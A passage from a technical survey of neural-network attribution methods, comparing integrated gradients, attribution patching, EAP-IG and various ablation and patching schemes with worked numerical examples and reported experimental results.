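For nearly linear models, the choice among these methods hardly matters. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) proves that if a method satisfies completeness, dummy and linearity, its scores for a smooth model equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also gives similar models similar scores, the model's curvature bounds the remainder. This bound grows with the number of inputs, so it is weak for images.

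### Attribution patching

The same Taylor approximation works for internal components. Suppose an experimenter patches an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on a clean prompt, where the two differ in some relevant detail. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in a metric *L*, such as the difference between two logits:

change in *L* ≈ (*e*_corrupted − *e*_clean) · ∂*L*/∂*e*

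Here *e* is the component's activation, and the derivative comes from the clean run. One forward pass on each of the two prompts records all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the derivatives. These three passes cover every component, whereas exact patching needs a separate forward pass for each component.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to edges, the connections through which one component's output enters another's input. For an edge from *u* to *v*, the score is

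(output of *u* on the corrupted prompt − output of *u* on the clean prompt) · ∂*L*/∂(input of *v*)

If the output of *u* changes from (1, 2) to (3, 1) and the derivative at the input of *v* is (0.5, −1), the score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. All edges out of *u* share the same difference and all edges into *v* share the same derivative, so the three passes are still enough to score every edge. A model with 1,000 components could have up to 499,500 edges, and exact patching would need a forward pass for each. To find a circuit, Syed and colleagues average the scores over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

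The method fails if the metric has no slope at the clean run. The KL divergence, a common metric, measures how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the clean run. It is zero on the clean run and can't go lower, so every derivative there is zero and every edge gets a score of zero. Curvature causes subtler errors. Syed and colleagues moved the activations of some edges gradually from clean to corrupted and found that the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the slope at the start overestimated the full effect.

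### Component scores along a path

EAP-IG, which *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced, replaces the single derivative with an average. It blends the embeddings of the two prompts in *m* steps, from corrupted to clean, and runs the model on each blend:

(output of *u* on the corrupted prompt − output of *u* on the clean prompt) · (1/*m*) Σ_k ∂*L*/∂(input of *v*) at blend *k*

The paper uses five steps. The KL divergence has a nonzero gradient away from the clean run, so EAP-IG can use it as a metric. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge the resulting circuits by KL divergence too. Both edge methods still need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one.

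EAP-IG moves the model's input along a straight line, but the component's activation may follow a curve, so despite its name the method does not compute integrated gradients for the component. Suppose the component computes *h* = *x*², the metric is *L* = *h*², and *x* is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching *h* changes the metric by −1. Each estimate below multiplies the change in *h*, also −1, by some average of the derivative 2*h*.

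| Method | Derivative | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | At the clean run: 2 | −2 |
| EAP-IG, many steps | Average as *x* moves from 0 to 1: 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Average of the clean and corrupted derivatives | (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | −1 |
| Integration over the activation | Average as *h* moves from 0 to 1: 1 | −1 |

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* includes a simple alternative that averages two derivatives. This average is exact here because the derivative changes linearly with *h*. A variant by Marks and colleagues integrates over the activation. It is exact for any smooth metric when the component's activation is a single number and nothing else changes, but it needs separate runs for components that feed into one another.

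| Method | Passes needed to score every component |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 forward per component, plus 2 forward to record activations |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | *m* forward and *m* backward, plus 2 forward |
| Integration over the activation | About *m* forward and *m* backward per layer, plus 2 forward |

An older method called conductance keeps the path through the input but restores completeness. At each step, it multiplies the derivative by the change in the neuron's activation. Lundstrom and colleagues describe it as a path method in which the earlier layers determine the path. The activation can rise and then fall, so the path may double back.

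### When the integral has a closed form

The integral is trivial for a linear model, whose gradient never changes. The next simplest case is one layer followed by one nonlinearity, *f* = *H*(*w* · *x*). Its derivative for each input is *w*ᵢ times a factor *H*′ that all the inputs share. Integration changes only that shared factor, which completeness then determines. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, give the result:

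IGᵢ = [*H*(*w* · *x*) − *H*(*w* · *x*′)] × *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) / (*w* · (*x* − *x*′))

For example, let *f* = ReLU(2*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 3) at (2, 1) with a zero baseline. The output rises from 0 to 2, and the inputs contribute 4 and 1 to the weighted sum. Integrated gradients split the increase of 2 in that 4:1 ratio, giving 1.6 to *x*₁ and 0.4 to *x*₂. This is the proportional rule of basic relevance propagation, applied to changes from a baseline. Setting only *x*₁ to zero lowers the output by 2, and setting only *x*₂ to zero lowers it by 1.

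Because integrated gradients are linear, the formula also covers a network with one hidden layer and a linear output. An analyst can apply it to each hidden neuron, multiply each result by that neuron's output weight, and add up the products.

Deeper ReLU networks are piecewise linear. The line from baseline to input crosses a finite number of pieces, and the gradient is constant within each, so the exact integral is a sum of gradients weighted by the fraction of the line inside each piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) showed how to find the points where the line passes from one piece to the next, and the tool *SyReNN* (2021) used the same approach. The number of pieces can be large, in which case the exact integral is most useful for checking how many sample points an approximation needs. If a ReLU network has no bias terms and the baseline is zero, one gradient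 is enough. In transformers, softmax and normalisation make the gradient vary continuously along the line, so analysts usually estimate the integral numerically.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau also derive a closed form for deep ReLU networks, but they define a feature's score differently, as a weighted average of the model's outputs over the whole input space. The analyst chooses the weights for each feature. One choice gives the average output when that feature keeps its value and all the others vary. A ReLU network divides input space into regions and is linear within each one, so its average over a region equals its value at the region's centre of mass. The score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the region's weight.

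Integrated gradients fall outside this framework because it requires models with almost identical outputs to get almost identical scores. Adding 0.001 × sin(10,000(*x*₁ − *x*₂)) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001, but at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, it raises the integrated gradient of *x*₁ by 10 and lowers that of *x*₂ by 10.

### The case for integrated gradients inside networks

*Interpretability*, a short post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for using integrated gradients to measure how strongly each feature in one layer influences each feature in the next. The integration path is a straight line in the earlier layer's activation space. The post adds consistency under changes of coordinates to the first four axioms above. Hidden layers have no natural axes, so an analyst can rotate the coordinates until the activation vector lies along a single axis.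 That axis should then get all the credit, since the others are inactive. The straight line from zero to the activation vector meets this requirement because the other axes stay at zero throughout, whereas on any other path some of them become active and can get credit.

Their proof has two weak points. It starts from the economics theorem that Lundstrom and colleagues found applies to networks only with an extra axiom, and it assumes that the path stays the same when the axes rotate. Shapley values recomputed on the new axes would also give all the credit to the one active direction.

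The post leaves the choice of baseline open. If each layer's baseline is its average activation, the scores may not add up from layer to layer, because the average output of a nonlinear layer usually differs from its output at the average input. To combine scores over a dataset, the researchers take the root mean square so that positive and negative scores don't cancel, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness.

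One commenter saw no reason to care about the derivative at the baseline and did not think attributions needed completeness. Someone replied, without much confidence, that scores need some kind of normalisation to count as attributions. Another commenter asked whether integrated gradients weren't strictly slower than ablating a feature to the baseline. They are slower for one pair of features, since ablation needs only a single forward pass. The researchers answered that for all pairs between two layers of *d* features, ablation needs *d*² forward passes, while integrated gradients need about *d* forward and backward passes per integration step. With 1,000 features and 20 steps, ablation takes a million forward passes, while integrated gradients take about 20,000 forward and 20,000 backward passes.

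This advantage depends on what the analyst measures. Finding each connection's effect on the final loss requires a separate run for every pair. But one run with a feature ablated shows the change in every feature of the next layer, so measuring one layer's influence on the next takes only *d* forward passes, and ablation needs less compute for that purpose.

### Saturated stretches of the path

Integrated gradients were meant to capture the part of the path where the output changes. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this on three image classifiers in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, which in Inception-v3 was on average 28% of the way along. Large positive and negative scores from the rest of the path cancelled out, so they added up to only 10% of the total, as completeness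 requires. But the vector of these scores was about 2.5 times as long as the vector from the first part, and over 1.7 times as long in the other two models.

The scores from the saturated stretch were also worse at ranking pixels. In a removal test where higher is better, they got 0.157 on Inception-v3, against 0.284 for the first stretch and 0.249 for the whole path. Miglani and colleagues therefore proposed Split IG, which drops the saturated stretch and loses 10% of the total. They also advise users to plot the model's output along the path before trusting the scores.

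Later methods either weight the points on the path or change the path. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) gives the general weighting formula, which multiplies the gradient at each point by a weight *g*(α) before integrating. Split IG is the case where *g* is 1 before the cut and 0 after it. Unless *g* is 1 everywhere, the scores generally no longer add up to the change in output. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) concentrates the weights where the output changes quickly and keeps them nearly even over flat and saturated stretches, so that noisy spikes in the gradient don't dominate.

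Guided Integrated Gradients uses the model's gradients to choose the path. Sarpong and Commey note that the method still satisfies completeness but not symmetry. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path that adds an image's broad shapes first and its fine detail later. A straight-line path adds both at the same rate, so fine detail can disturb the gradients before the image has a recognisable shape.

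## What do ablation and patching measure?

Ablation and activation patching measure exactly how the output responds to a particular change in a component. Researchers often treat this response as the component's true importance when they grade attribution scores, but it is ground truth only for that change.

### Four replacement values

Later layers always need some input, so removing a component means replacing its output with something else. Four choices are common:

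- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset.
- Resample ablation uses its output on another input drawn at random, usually repeated for several draws.
- Counterfactual replacement uses its output on a matched input that differs in one relevant detail, such as a name.

Suppose a component adds twice its output to a logit. Its output is 5 on the current prompt, 4 on average and 3 on a matched prompt with a different name. Zero ablation lowers the logit by 10, mean ablation by 2 and counterfactual replacement by 4. All three results are correct, but they measure different effects. Most of the component's output is nearly constant across prompts. Zero ablation includes this constant part, mean ablation measures only the difference from the average output, and counterfactual replacement measures only the effect of changing the name.

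Mean and resample ablation give the same average effect if the later layers are linear, but can differ otherwise. For example, if a component outputs 3 on half of all inputs and −3 on the other half, mean ablation replaces its output with 0, a value it never outputs.

An ablation can do damage both by deleting information about the input and by inserting false information, which Li and Janson (2024) call spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. The false information may make later layers treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream in a way that never arose in training.

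To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant output that changes the model's predictions least. A constant carries no information about the input, so substituting one already deletes all the information the original output carried about it. Any additional change from zero, mean or resample ablation must come from spoofing. They compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification (IOI) prompts.

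| Replacement | Damage from the best constant, as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11% | 0.59 |
| Resample | 18% | 0.83 |
| Mean | 33% | 0.83 |
| Best constant | 100% | 0.91 |

For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero ablation was therefore spoofing. Even the best constant doesn't remove spoofing entirely, because any value may convey information to later layers. Counterfactual replacement can instead restore some of the information that the experimenter meant to remove, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

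Ablation results also depend on implementation details. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two ways of zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small on a copying task. The corrected version acts before the head's output matrix, and the simpler version does not. The effects measured by the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and none of the five most important heads in one version were among the top five in the other.

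### Values that the model never produces

Patching can create a combination of activations that no input produces, even when each replacement value is normal on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations that always stay within a circle of radius 1. Patching the first coordinate of the possible point (1, 0) into another possible point, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre. They prove that, with enough patches, this happens for any region except a box aligned with the axes. They also measure such departures in three common intervention methods on trained models.

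A departure is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. But it can mislead by activating a hidden pathway that no natural input uses and producing the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions depended on the pathways by switching them off.

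On a task about choosing "he" or "she", a patched activation's distance from the nearest natural one did worse than chance at identifying the misleading successes. Methods that search for the best direction to patch were especially prone to such successes. For three of the four kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of these methods' successes on this task came mainly through the planted pathways.

The problem seems rarer in unaltered models. In GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. However, the figure was about 30% for one restricted search method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. The detector is unreliable when each neuron stays within its normal range but their combination is abnormal, so the low figures do not rule out other hidden pathways.

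One remedy is to use only replacement values that fit the rest of the input. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, illustrate a drawback of this with a model *f* = *x*₁ that has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 or both 1 with equal probability. The average output is 0.5 and the output at (1, 1) is 1, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the inputs.

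If the replacement for *x*₁ has to match *x*₂, then keeping *x*₂ at 1 forces *x*₁ to be 1 as well. As a result, *x*₂ seems to raise the output, and Shapley values give each input 0.25. If the replacement ignores the other input, *x*₁ gets 0.5 and *x*₂ gets 0. Only these latter values describe the model, which never uses *x*₂, but computing them requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur. Isolating one input's effect can therefore conflict with the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues, unless training has prepared the model for unusual combinations.

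An abnormal state can also lower performance simply because the disturbance is large. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) therefore proposes measuring, as a control, how much of the effect any perturbation of the same size at the same place would cause.

### Removing 604 connections one at a time

Large models have too many components to test every one under every replacement, but flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision, is small enough. It has 64 cell types, repeated across 721 columns, and 604 connections between types, each with one adjustable strength. In *FlyHack*, Aashish Dhawan intervened on every connection in ten trained versions of the model and compared the results with two gradient methods.

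Dhawan measured two behaviours. The first is the model's response to a moving striped pattern in the true direction of motion. The second is its reversed response to a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap at every step. If *M* is the size of the response, the effect of a connection is

(*M* of the intact model − *M* after the intervention) / *M* of the intact model

There were three kinds of replacement for the current that a connection carries:

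- zero
- a held-out mean, which is the connection's average current on six clips that move in other directions
- a counterfactual, which is the current recorded frame by frame on the clip for the other behaviour.

The gradient methods were integrated gradients and first-order edge attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a single gradient. A zero-aligned score estimates the effect of removing the whole current. For the other two replacements, a matched score also accounts for the current that the experimenter puts back.

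Dhawan used two main measures of agreement. Spearman correlation compares the order of the 604 connections by score with their order by measured effect. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well the scores separate the 20 connections with the largest effects from the other 584. It is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the top 20 scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the rest, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column below gives the share of the true top 20 that were also in the method's top 20.

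| Method | Score built for | Tested against | Spearman, first behaviour | Spearman, second behaviour | AUROC | Top-20 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Zero | 0.777 | 0.614 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.122 | 0.007 | 0.918 | 0.440 |
| Integrated gradients | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.565 | 0.385 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| Integrated gradients | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.218 | −0.061 | 0.927 | 0.453 |
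| Integrated gradients | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.638 | 0.118 | 0.948 | 0.490 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.886 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Held-out mean | 0.190 | 0.062 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Edge attribution patching | Held-out mean | Held-out mean | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Edge attribution patching | Zero | Counterfactual | 0.279 | −0.033 | 0.943 | 0.480 |
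| Edge attribution patching | Counterfactual | Counterfactual | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.961 | 0.570 |

Matching the score to the intervention raised the average Spearman correlation of edge attribution patching from 0.126 to 0.872 for held-out-mean replacement. The correlation also rose among connections with large effects, from 0.132 to 0.783, so the improvement was not limited to connections with tiny effects, whose order is mostly noise.

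AUROC changed much less, from 0.933 to 0.970, and stayed above 0.91 in every row. Even a score built for the wrong intervention could identify most of the important connections, though it gave little indication of how much each one mattered. Dhawan had predicted an AUROC of 0.75 or less on the second behaviour in at least six of the ten models.

When only 20 of 604 connections count as important, a method can have a high AUROC and still rank many less important connections above the important ones. At an AUROC of 0.933, an average of 39 less important connections outrank each of the true top 20. Even the best method placed only about 13 of the 20 in its own top 20.

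Integrated gradients had the lower Spearman correlation in every matched comparison, despite using many more gradients. This is probably because its path weakens all 604 connections together, so much of the path runs through networks that barely function. Each real intervention changes one connection in an otherwise intact network, and a single gradient taken at the intact network is closer to those conditions.

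Ranking connections by their exact individual effects did not identify a small working circuit. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connections, set the others to zero and tested the network on eight clips. A clip counted as a success if the response was within 45° of the intact model's direction and between half and double its size, and the network's activity stayed within bounds. The median number of connections needed to succeed on six clips was 320 when ranked by either true single-connection effects or integrated gradients, and all 604 when ranked by edge attribution patching. A direct search for good combinations did not succeed on six clips with 60 or fewer connections in any of the ten models.

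Much smaller circuits seemed to work when the replacement was each connection's average current on the same clip. In 16 of 20 cases, the search then reached six clips, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only three of these 16 sets contained a path from a light-sensitive cell to the output, so the other 13 could not have carried visual information. The answers came from the replacement currents, which differed from clip to clip.

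### Compensation for a lost component

McGrath and colleagues found that removing a layer from the language model they studied usually did less damage than the layer's direct effect implied, because later layers compensated for the loss. They named this compensation the Hydra effect.

When McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit of the most probable token. Late MLP layers, which normally push that logit down, also pushed it down less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the drop in the logit. Earlier researchers had seen backup heads in GPT-2 small and suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation, because their model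 was trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that models also compensate for the removal of single heads, across several model families and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

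The final normalisation alone causes some of this compensation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. In the earlier example of two blocks that each write (3, 4), this amplification made up for the whole loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide.

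They also found neurons that normally counteract a head's contribution and do so less once the head is removed. But self-repair varied greatly from one token to the next, and sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation. It may do only limited harm to circuit research, since a few components matter far more than the rest and remain detectable even when their measured effects shrink.

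### Counterweights in the intact model

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the compensating components are already at work in the intact model, although the word "repair" suggests that they switch on after the damage. The earlier example fits this account, because B constantly opposes A in the intact model and removing A also removes that opposition.

A single ablation shows only one altered state, so it can't distinguish constant opposition from a backup that switches on. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal gradually. They asked four language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a similar false one. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the core, carried slightly more than half of the signal that separated right from wrong answers.

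They measured each change to a core neuron as a "dose". If its value is *a* on the prompt and *a*′ on the partner prompt, replacing it with *v* gives the dose

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*′ − *a*)

where *m* is the midpoint between *a* and *a*′. Suppose that *a* is 6, *a*′ is 2 and the average over the dataset is 5.

| Replacement | Value | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Dataset mean | 5 | 0.5 |
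| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 |

A dose of 0 removes the signal that distinguishes true from false. In this example, mean ablation removes only half of the signal, while zero ablation reverses it and doubles its strength. The dose also varies between pairs. If the two values were 4.5 and 3.5, zero ablation would give a dose of −8. Standard ablations therefore apply a different, uncontrolled dose to every prompt.

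Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each of 81 later units, such as neurons, supported the correct answer at each dose. Between doses of 1 and −1, this contribution approximately followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant for each unit and class of statement, and γ is the unit's fixed response to the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight. For example, a unit with an own value of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5 contributes −1 in the intact model, 0.5 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. The unit follows the same rule at every dose, but an experimenter who sees only the intact model and one ablation would conclude that it had changed its behavior to compensate, by an amount that depends on the dose.

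Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5, where the median error was 9% of each unit's range. A backup that switched on at some threshold would have bent the line, so the result favours the counterweight explanation. It doesn't prove that the response is exactly straight, and the response levelled off beyond a dose of −1. The rule also held for seven of the ten heads they could test in the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, and all seven were counterweights.

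The main experiment covers one task and one answer position. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere.

If the opposition is always present, there should be some trace of it in the weights. Ahmad and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between the core neuron's writing vector and each later unit's reading weights, then compared it with the similarities for 2,000 random readers in the same layer. This measure is close to a virtual weight with the vector lengths removed, and it can be computed without running the model. Its rank correlation with the size of γ ranged from 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

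The statistic predicts which units respond strongly, but not whether they oppose or reinforce the core. It covers only the direct path from the core to the unit. It also correlated about equally well with the size of a unit's contribution in the intact model, so it may reflect the unit's general importance to the task as much as the strength of the coupling.

### When patching and ablation disagree

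Patching and ablation can lead to opposite conclusions even if removing one component doesn't change what the others do. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for a simplified model that chooses between two answers. The model chooses answer A if its score is positive and answer B if its score is negative. Component *i* adds βᵢαᵢ(*x*) to the score on prompt *x*, where βᵢ is fixed and αᵢ(*x*) depends on the prompt.

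Patching the component from a donor prompt *x*_A into a receiving prompt *x*_B changes the score by

βᵢ[αᵢ(*x*_A) − αᵢ(*x*_B)]

Ablating the component on the receiving prompt changes the score by

−βᵢαᵢ(*x*_B)

The first quantity is the contrast between the two prompts, and the second is the component's level on one of them. Neither bounds the other. Khemais gives a construction with any number of redundant components, but two are enough to show the result.

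| Run | First component adds | Second component adds | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor prompt | 1 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Receiving prompt | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | B |
| Receiving prompt, first component patched | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Receiving prompt, first component ablated | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | B |

Patching either of the two components flips the answer, but ablating either one leaves it unchanged. Each component is therefore sufficient to change the answer but not necessary to maintain it. Patching alone would suggest that each component controls the decision, while ablation alone would suggest that neither matters.

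Khemais tested the idea on small transformers trained to look up values in a list of key-value pairs. A marker in the prompt shows whether the next token is the key itself or a disguised version that the network must first decode. In one network, patching the output of the first MLP layer flipped the answer in 85% of cases. The median patch moved the score 1.043 times as far as needed to match the donor prompt. But when Khemais removed the corresponding signal from that layer's weights, the network still answered 57% of the receiving prompts correctly.

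The two interventions therefore disagreed about the same component of a trained network, although 43% wrong answers does not suggest that the component was dispensable. The experiment is weak evidence that redundancy caused the disagreement, because the search had found only one component in this network that could flip the answer by itself.

Compensation violates the theorem's assumption that removing one component leaves the others' contributions unchanged. Khemais measured the size of such interactions in 39 ablations across five networks. The larger the interaction, the less often the simplified model predicted the network's answer, with a rank correlation of −0.83. In the first 14 ablations, a clear cut-off seemed to separate negligible interactions from the rest, but it failed when Khemais tested it on the other 25.

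## How does each method fail when the model is nonlinear?

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so every method gives it the same scores. In a nonlinear model the slope varies, and the methods take it from different places. Ancona and colleagues show that the score of an input *x*ᵢ, with a zero baseline, is in each case *x*ᵢ times some version of the slope:

- Gradient times input uses the slope at the actual input.
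- Integrated gradients use the average slope as all the inputs grow together from zero.
- Single-input ablation uses the average slope as *x*ᵢ grows alone, with the other inputs already at their full values.
- Basic relevance propagation replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with its output divided by its input, *f*(*z*)/*z*. This amounts to freezing that ratio.

Four small functions show what these choices lead to.

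- **Saturation:** min(*x*₁ + *x*₂, 1) at (1, 1), where the output is 1.
- **Product:** *x*₁*x*₂ at (2, 3), where the output is 6.
- **Attention:** the sigmoid of an attention score that moves from 4 to −4.
- **Normalisation:** a stream (3, 4), made of two equal halves, divided by its length and read along (1, 0). The output is 0.6.

| Method | Saturation | Product | Attention | Normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
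| Gradient times input | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 0.141 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 3 and 3 | 0.964 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Frozen nonlinearity | 0.5 and 0.5, or 0 and 0 | 0 and 6 | 0 | 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Removing one part | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 | 0.964 | 0 and 0 |
| Removing both parts | 1 | 6 | (only one part) | 0.6 |

For attention, the baseline is the score of −4, and the gradient method multiplies the slope by the change of 8. For normalisation, the baseline is a stream of zeros, and the formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

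### Saturation

At (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2, but the output is capped at 1, so the slope and gradient times input are both zero. Removing one input leaves a sum of 1, so the output stays at 1. Someone who used both methods would conclude that neither input matters, even though removing both lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The two methods agree here only by coincidence. At (0.8, 0.8) the slope is still zero, but removing one input lowers the output from 1 to 0.8. Agreement between methods is also weak evidence of faithfulness in trained models. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and a simpler baseline on learned features. The methods' agreement with one another did not predict their agreement with the measured causal effects.

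Integrated gradients give each input 0.5. These scores add up to the effect of removing both inputs, but neither matches the effect of removing one. The effect of *x*₁ is 0 when *x*₂ is present and 1 when it is absent. Deng and colleagues describe perturbation methods as weighted averages of such effects. Single-input ablation puts all the weight on the case where every other input is present, so it gives *x*₁ a score of 0. Shapley values average the two cases and also give 0.5.

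### Products

For the product *x*₁*x*₂, the effect of *x*₁ is 6 when *x*₂ is present and 0 when it is absent. Single-input ablation therefore assigns the full output of 6 to each input, counting it twice. Gradient times input does the same, because the product is linear in each input separately.

The excess is the interaction term, the product of the two changes, so it depends on the baseline. It is 2 × 3 = 6 with a zero baseline and 1 × 2 = 2 with a baseline of (1, 1).

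Integrated gradients give each input half of the output, as they did for saturation, even though either input was enough there and both are necessary here. One score per input cannot distinguish the two cases, so an analyst has to remove the inputs both separately and together to tell them apart.

Freezing one factor correctly predicts what happens when the other goes to zero, but wrongly implies that the frozen one has no effect.

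DeepLIFT, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposed as a remedy for zero gradients, also fails on products. It replaces the slope of each unit with the change in the unit's output from the baseline, divided by the change in its input. Ancona and colleagues give the example ReLU(*x*₁ − 1) × ReLU(*x*₂), which equals 3 at (2, 3) and 0 at the zero baseline.

The first unit's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its average slope is 0.5. If the product keeps its ordinary derivatives, *x*₁ gets 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3 and *x*₂ gets 3 × 1 × 1 = 3. The total of 6 is twice the actual change of 3. Integrated gradients give 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to the actual change. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT also failed to give meaningful results on recurrent networks, whose gates multiply signals.

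### Attention scores

Suppose a head can attend to two positions, one holding a value of 1 and the other a value of 0. Its output is its attention weight on the first position, which is the sigmoid of the first position's score minus the second's. If a changed word moves this difference from 4 to −4, the weight falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a drop of 0.964.

The slope of the sigmoid at 4 is 0.0177, so the first-order estimate is 8 × 0.0177 = 0.141, or 15% of the true drop. The sigmoid is equally flat at −4, so using the slope on the altered prompt, or averaging the slopes at the two ends, gives 0.141 again. Halfway between them, the slope is 0.25, which gives an estimate of 2. A first-order estimate can be much too small or much too large, depending on where the analyst takes the slope.

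Integrated gradients are exact in this example because only one quantity changes, so completeness determines its score. Approximating the integral with only five evenly spaced points gives 0.968. If the changed word also altered the value at the first position, the head's output would be a product of two changing quantities, weight and value, and the method would have to split the attribution between them, as before.

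Freezing the attention pattern attributes 0.982 to the value and nothing to the score. This correctly predicts the effect of setting the value to zero, but misses any effect a word has on where the head attends. Similarly, freezing the decay in a recurrence misses an input's effect on how much of the old state decays.

### Normalisation

The two equal halves behave like the two identical blocks in the VideoMamba example. Freezing the length gives each half an attribution of 0.3, but removing either half leaves the output at 0.6.

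The error is different when the two parts point in different directions. Suppose one part writes (3, 0) and the other writes (0, 4). With the length frozen, the first gets 0.6 and the second gets 0, because the second writes nothing in the direction the output reads. But removing the second part shortens the stream to 3 and raises the output from 0.6 to 1. Gradient times input gives the first part 0.384 and the second −0.384, so it at least shows that the second part lowers the output.

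Integrated gradients can miss almost all of the attribution when the integral is approximated numerically. The direction never changes between the zero baseline and the full stream, so the output rises from 0 to 0.6 extremely close to the baseline and stays at 0.6 for the rest of the path. If the length formula adds 0.00001 under the square root, an average over 20 evenly spaced points captures less than 0.001 of this rise, and 300 points capture about 0.15. The exact integral gives 0.3 to each of the equal halves, but an ordinary approximation would give them almost nothing. Checking whether the scores add up to 0.6 would reveal the error.

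### The same function written in different ways

The table gives two results for the frozen version of saturation because the result depends on how the function is written. With *s* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, an analyst can treat min(*s*, 1) as a single unit. Its input is 2 and its output is 1, so the frozen ratio is 0.5 and each input gets 0.5. The same function can also be written as *s* − ReLU(*s* − 1). The ReLU is on, so freezing its gate leaves *s* − (*s* − 1) = 1. The inputs cancel, so each gets 0 and the constant gets the entire output.

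DeepLIFT gives 0.5 to each input under both formulas. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) lists among DeepLIFT's advantages over gradient times input that it avoids assigning credit to constants.

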